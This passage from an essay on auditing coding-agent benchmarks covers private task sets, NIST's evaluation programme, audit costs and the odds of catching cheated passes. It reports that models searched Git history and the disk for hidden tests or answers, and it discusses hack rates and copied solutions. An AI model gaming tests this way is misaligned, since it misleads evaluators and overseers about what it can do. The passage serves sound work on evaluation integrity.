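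Agents also look for shortcuts on problems they have never seen. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment that the answer could not leak into. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer. They searched the project's history, then the files where Git stores that history, and then the whole disk for newer code or hidden tests. A private benchmark therefore needs the same isolation and transcript review as a public one. Gui released the transcripts, so others can check this finding.

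A common compromise is to publish part of the set, as Pigott did with 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks. This helps outsiders judge task quality, but even if they found no faults in 24 tasks drawn at random, about ten of the 100 could still be broken. A score on 24 tasks would also have a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, too wide to confirm the score on the full set.

A neutral body could hold the private tasks instead. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will grade models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an initial focus on models that interpret images and text, so the programme is not yet a solution for coding agents. Readers would still depend on NIST to find the broken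 tasks, though NIST has no model on the leaderboard.

The best arrangement for agent benchmarks is probably a public task set that anyone can audit and a private set built the same way, with a score for each. A much higher score on the public set would suggest leakage. Maintainers can publish the private tasks when they retire them, so outsiders can check the old scores.

### Objections to requiring an audit

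The most serious objection is cost. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430 individual task reviews by engineers. People's time in the SWE-Bench Pro repair cost roughly $55 per task, and at that rate human review of the invented benchmark would cost about $11,000. A university group might not have that much, so a strict rule could leave benchmarking to the companies whose models are being tested. Chandra suggests in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that a community effort may be more manageable than one by a single organisation.

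A fairer rule would require every row of the report but allow "not done" as an entry. Stating the version, the scaffold, the internet access and the excluded tasks takes almost no work, and a do-nothing run takes little. Small teams could publish those, and companies that use a score to sell a product could pay for the rest. Reuel and colleagues take a similar approach with cards that can be incomplete, show readers what is missing and have no pass mark.

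Audits could also become a formality. Reuel and colleagues observe that people have not widely adopted forms and checklists of this kind, partly because filling them in duplicates other work. A box marked "checked for contamination" would add little even if everyone ticked it. Counts are harder to fake, especially if each finding cites its evidence, as Shao and colleagues require, so that another reader can repeat the judgment. A developer could still choose a weak attacker to get a low hack rate, but readers would see that in the row for attacker and budget.

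An audit that finds nothing can also make a score look safer than it is. Shao and colleagues' judge caught 76% of the copied solutions in a hand-labelled sample. If the review in the invented report caught the same share of cheated passes, the ten it found would be out of about 13, and the corrected score would fall from 73.3% to 71.6%.

If the same review had read all 142 passes and found no cheating, that would be fairly strong evidence that there was little or none. If three passes were cheated, the review would miss all three only about 1% of the time (0.24³), assuming that it catches each one independently. The evidence would be much weaker if the review covered only some of the passes. If reviewers had read a random 30% of them, they would have had a 23% chance (0.3 × 0.76) of catching each cheated pass. They would then have missed all of eleven cheated passes, worth six points, about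 6% of the time.

This arithmetic holds only for kinds of cheating that the reviewers know how to recognise. For a new kind, the detection rate could be close to zero, and reading every transcript wouldn't help. Kouremetis and colleagues note that NIST earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Anyone relying on that figure would have been unprepared for the rate that Kouremetis and colleagues found, even allowing for their broader definition of cheating. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agent, scaffold or grader changes. The date in the invented report matters for the same reason, since its 5.0% hack rate applies only to the attacker that the maintainers used in November 2026.
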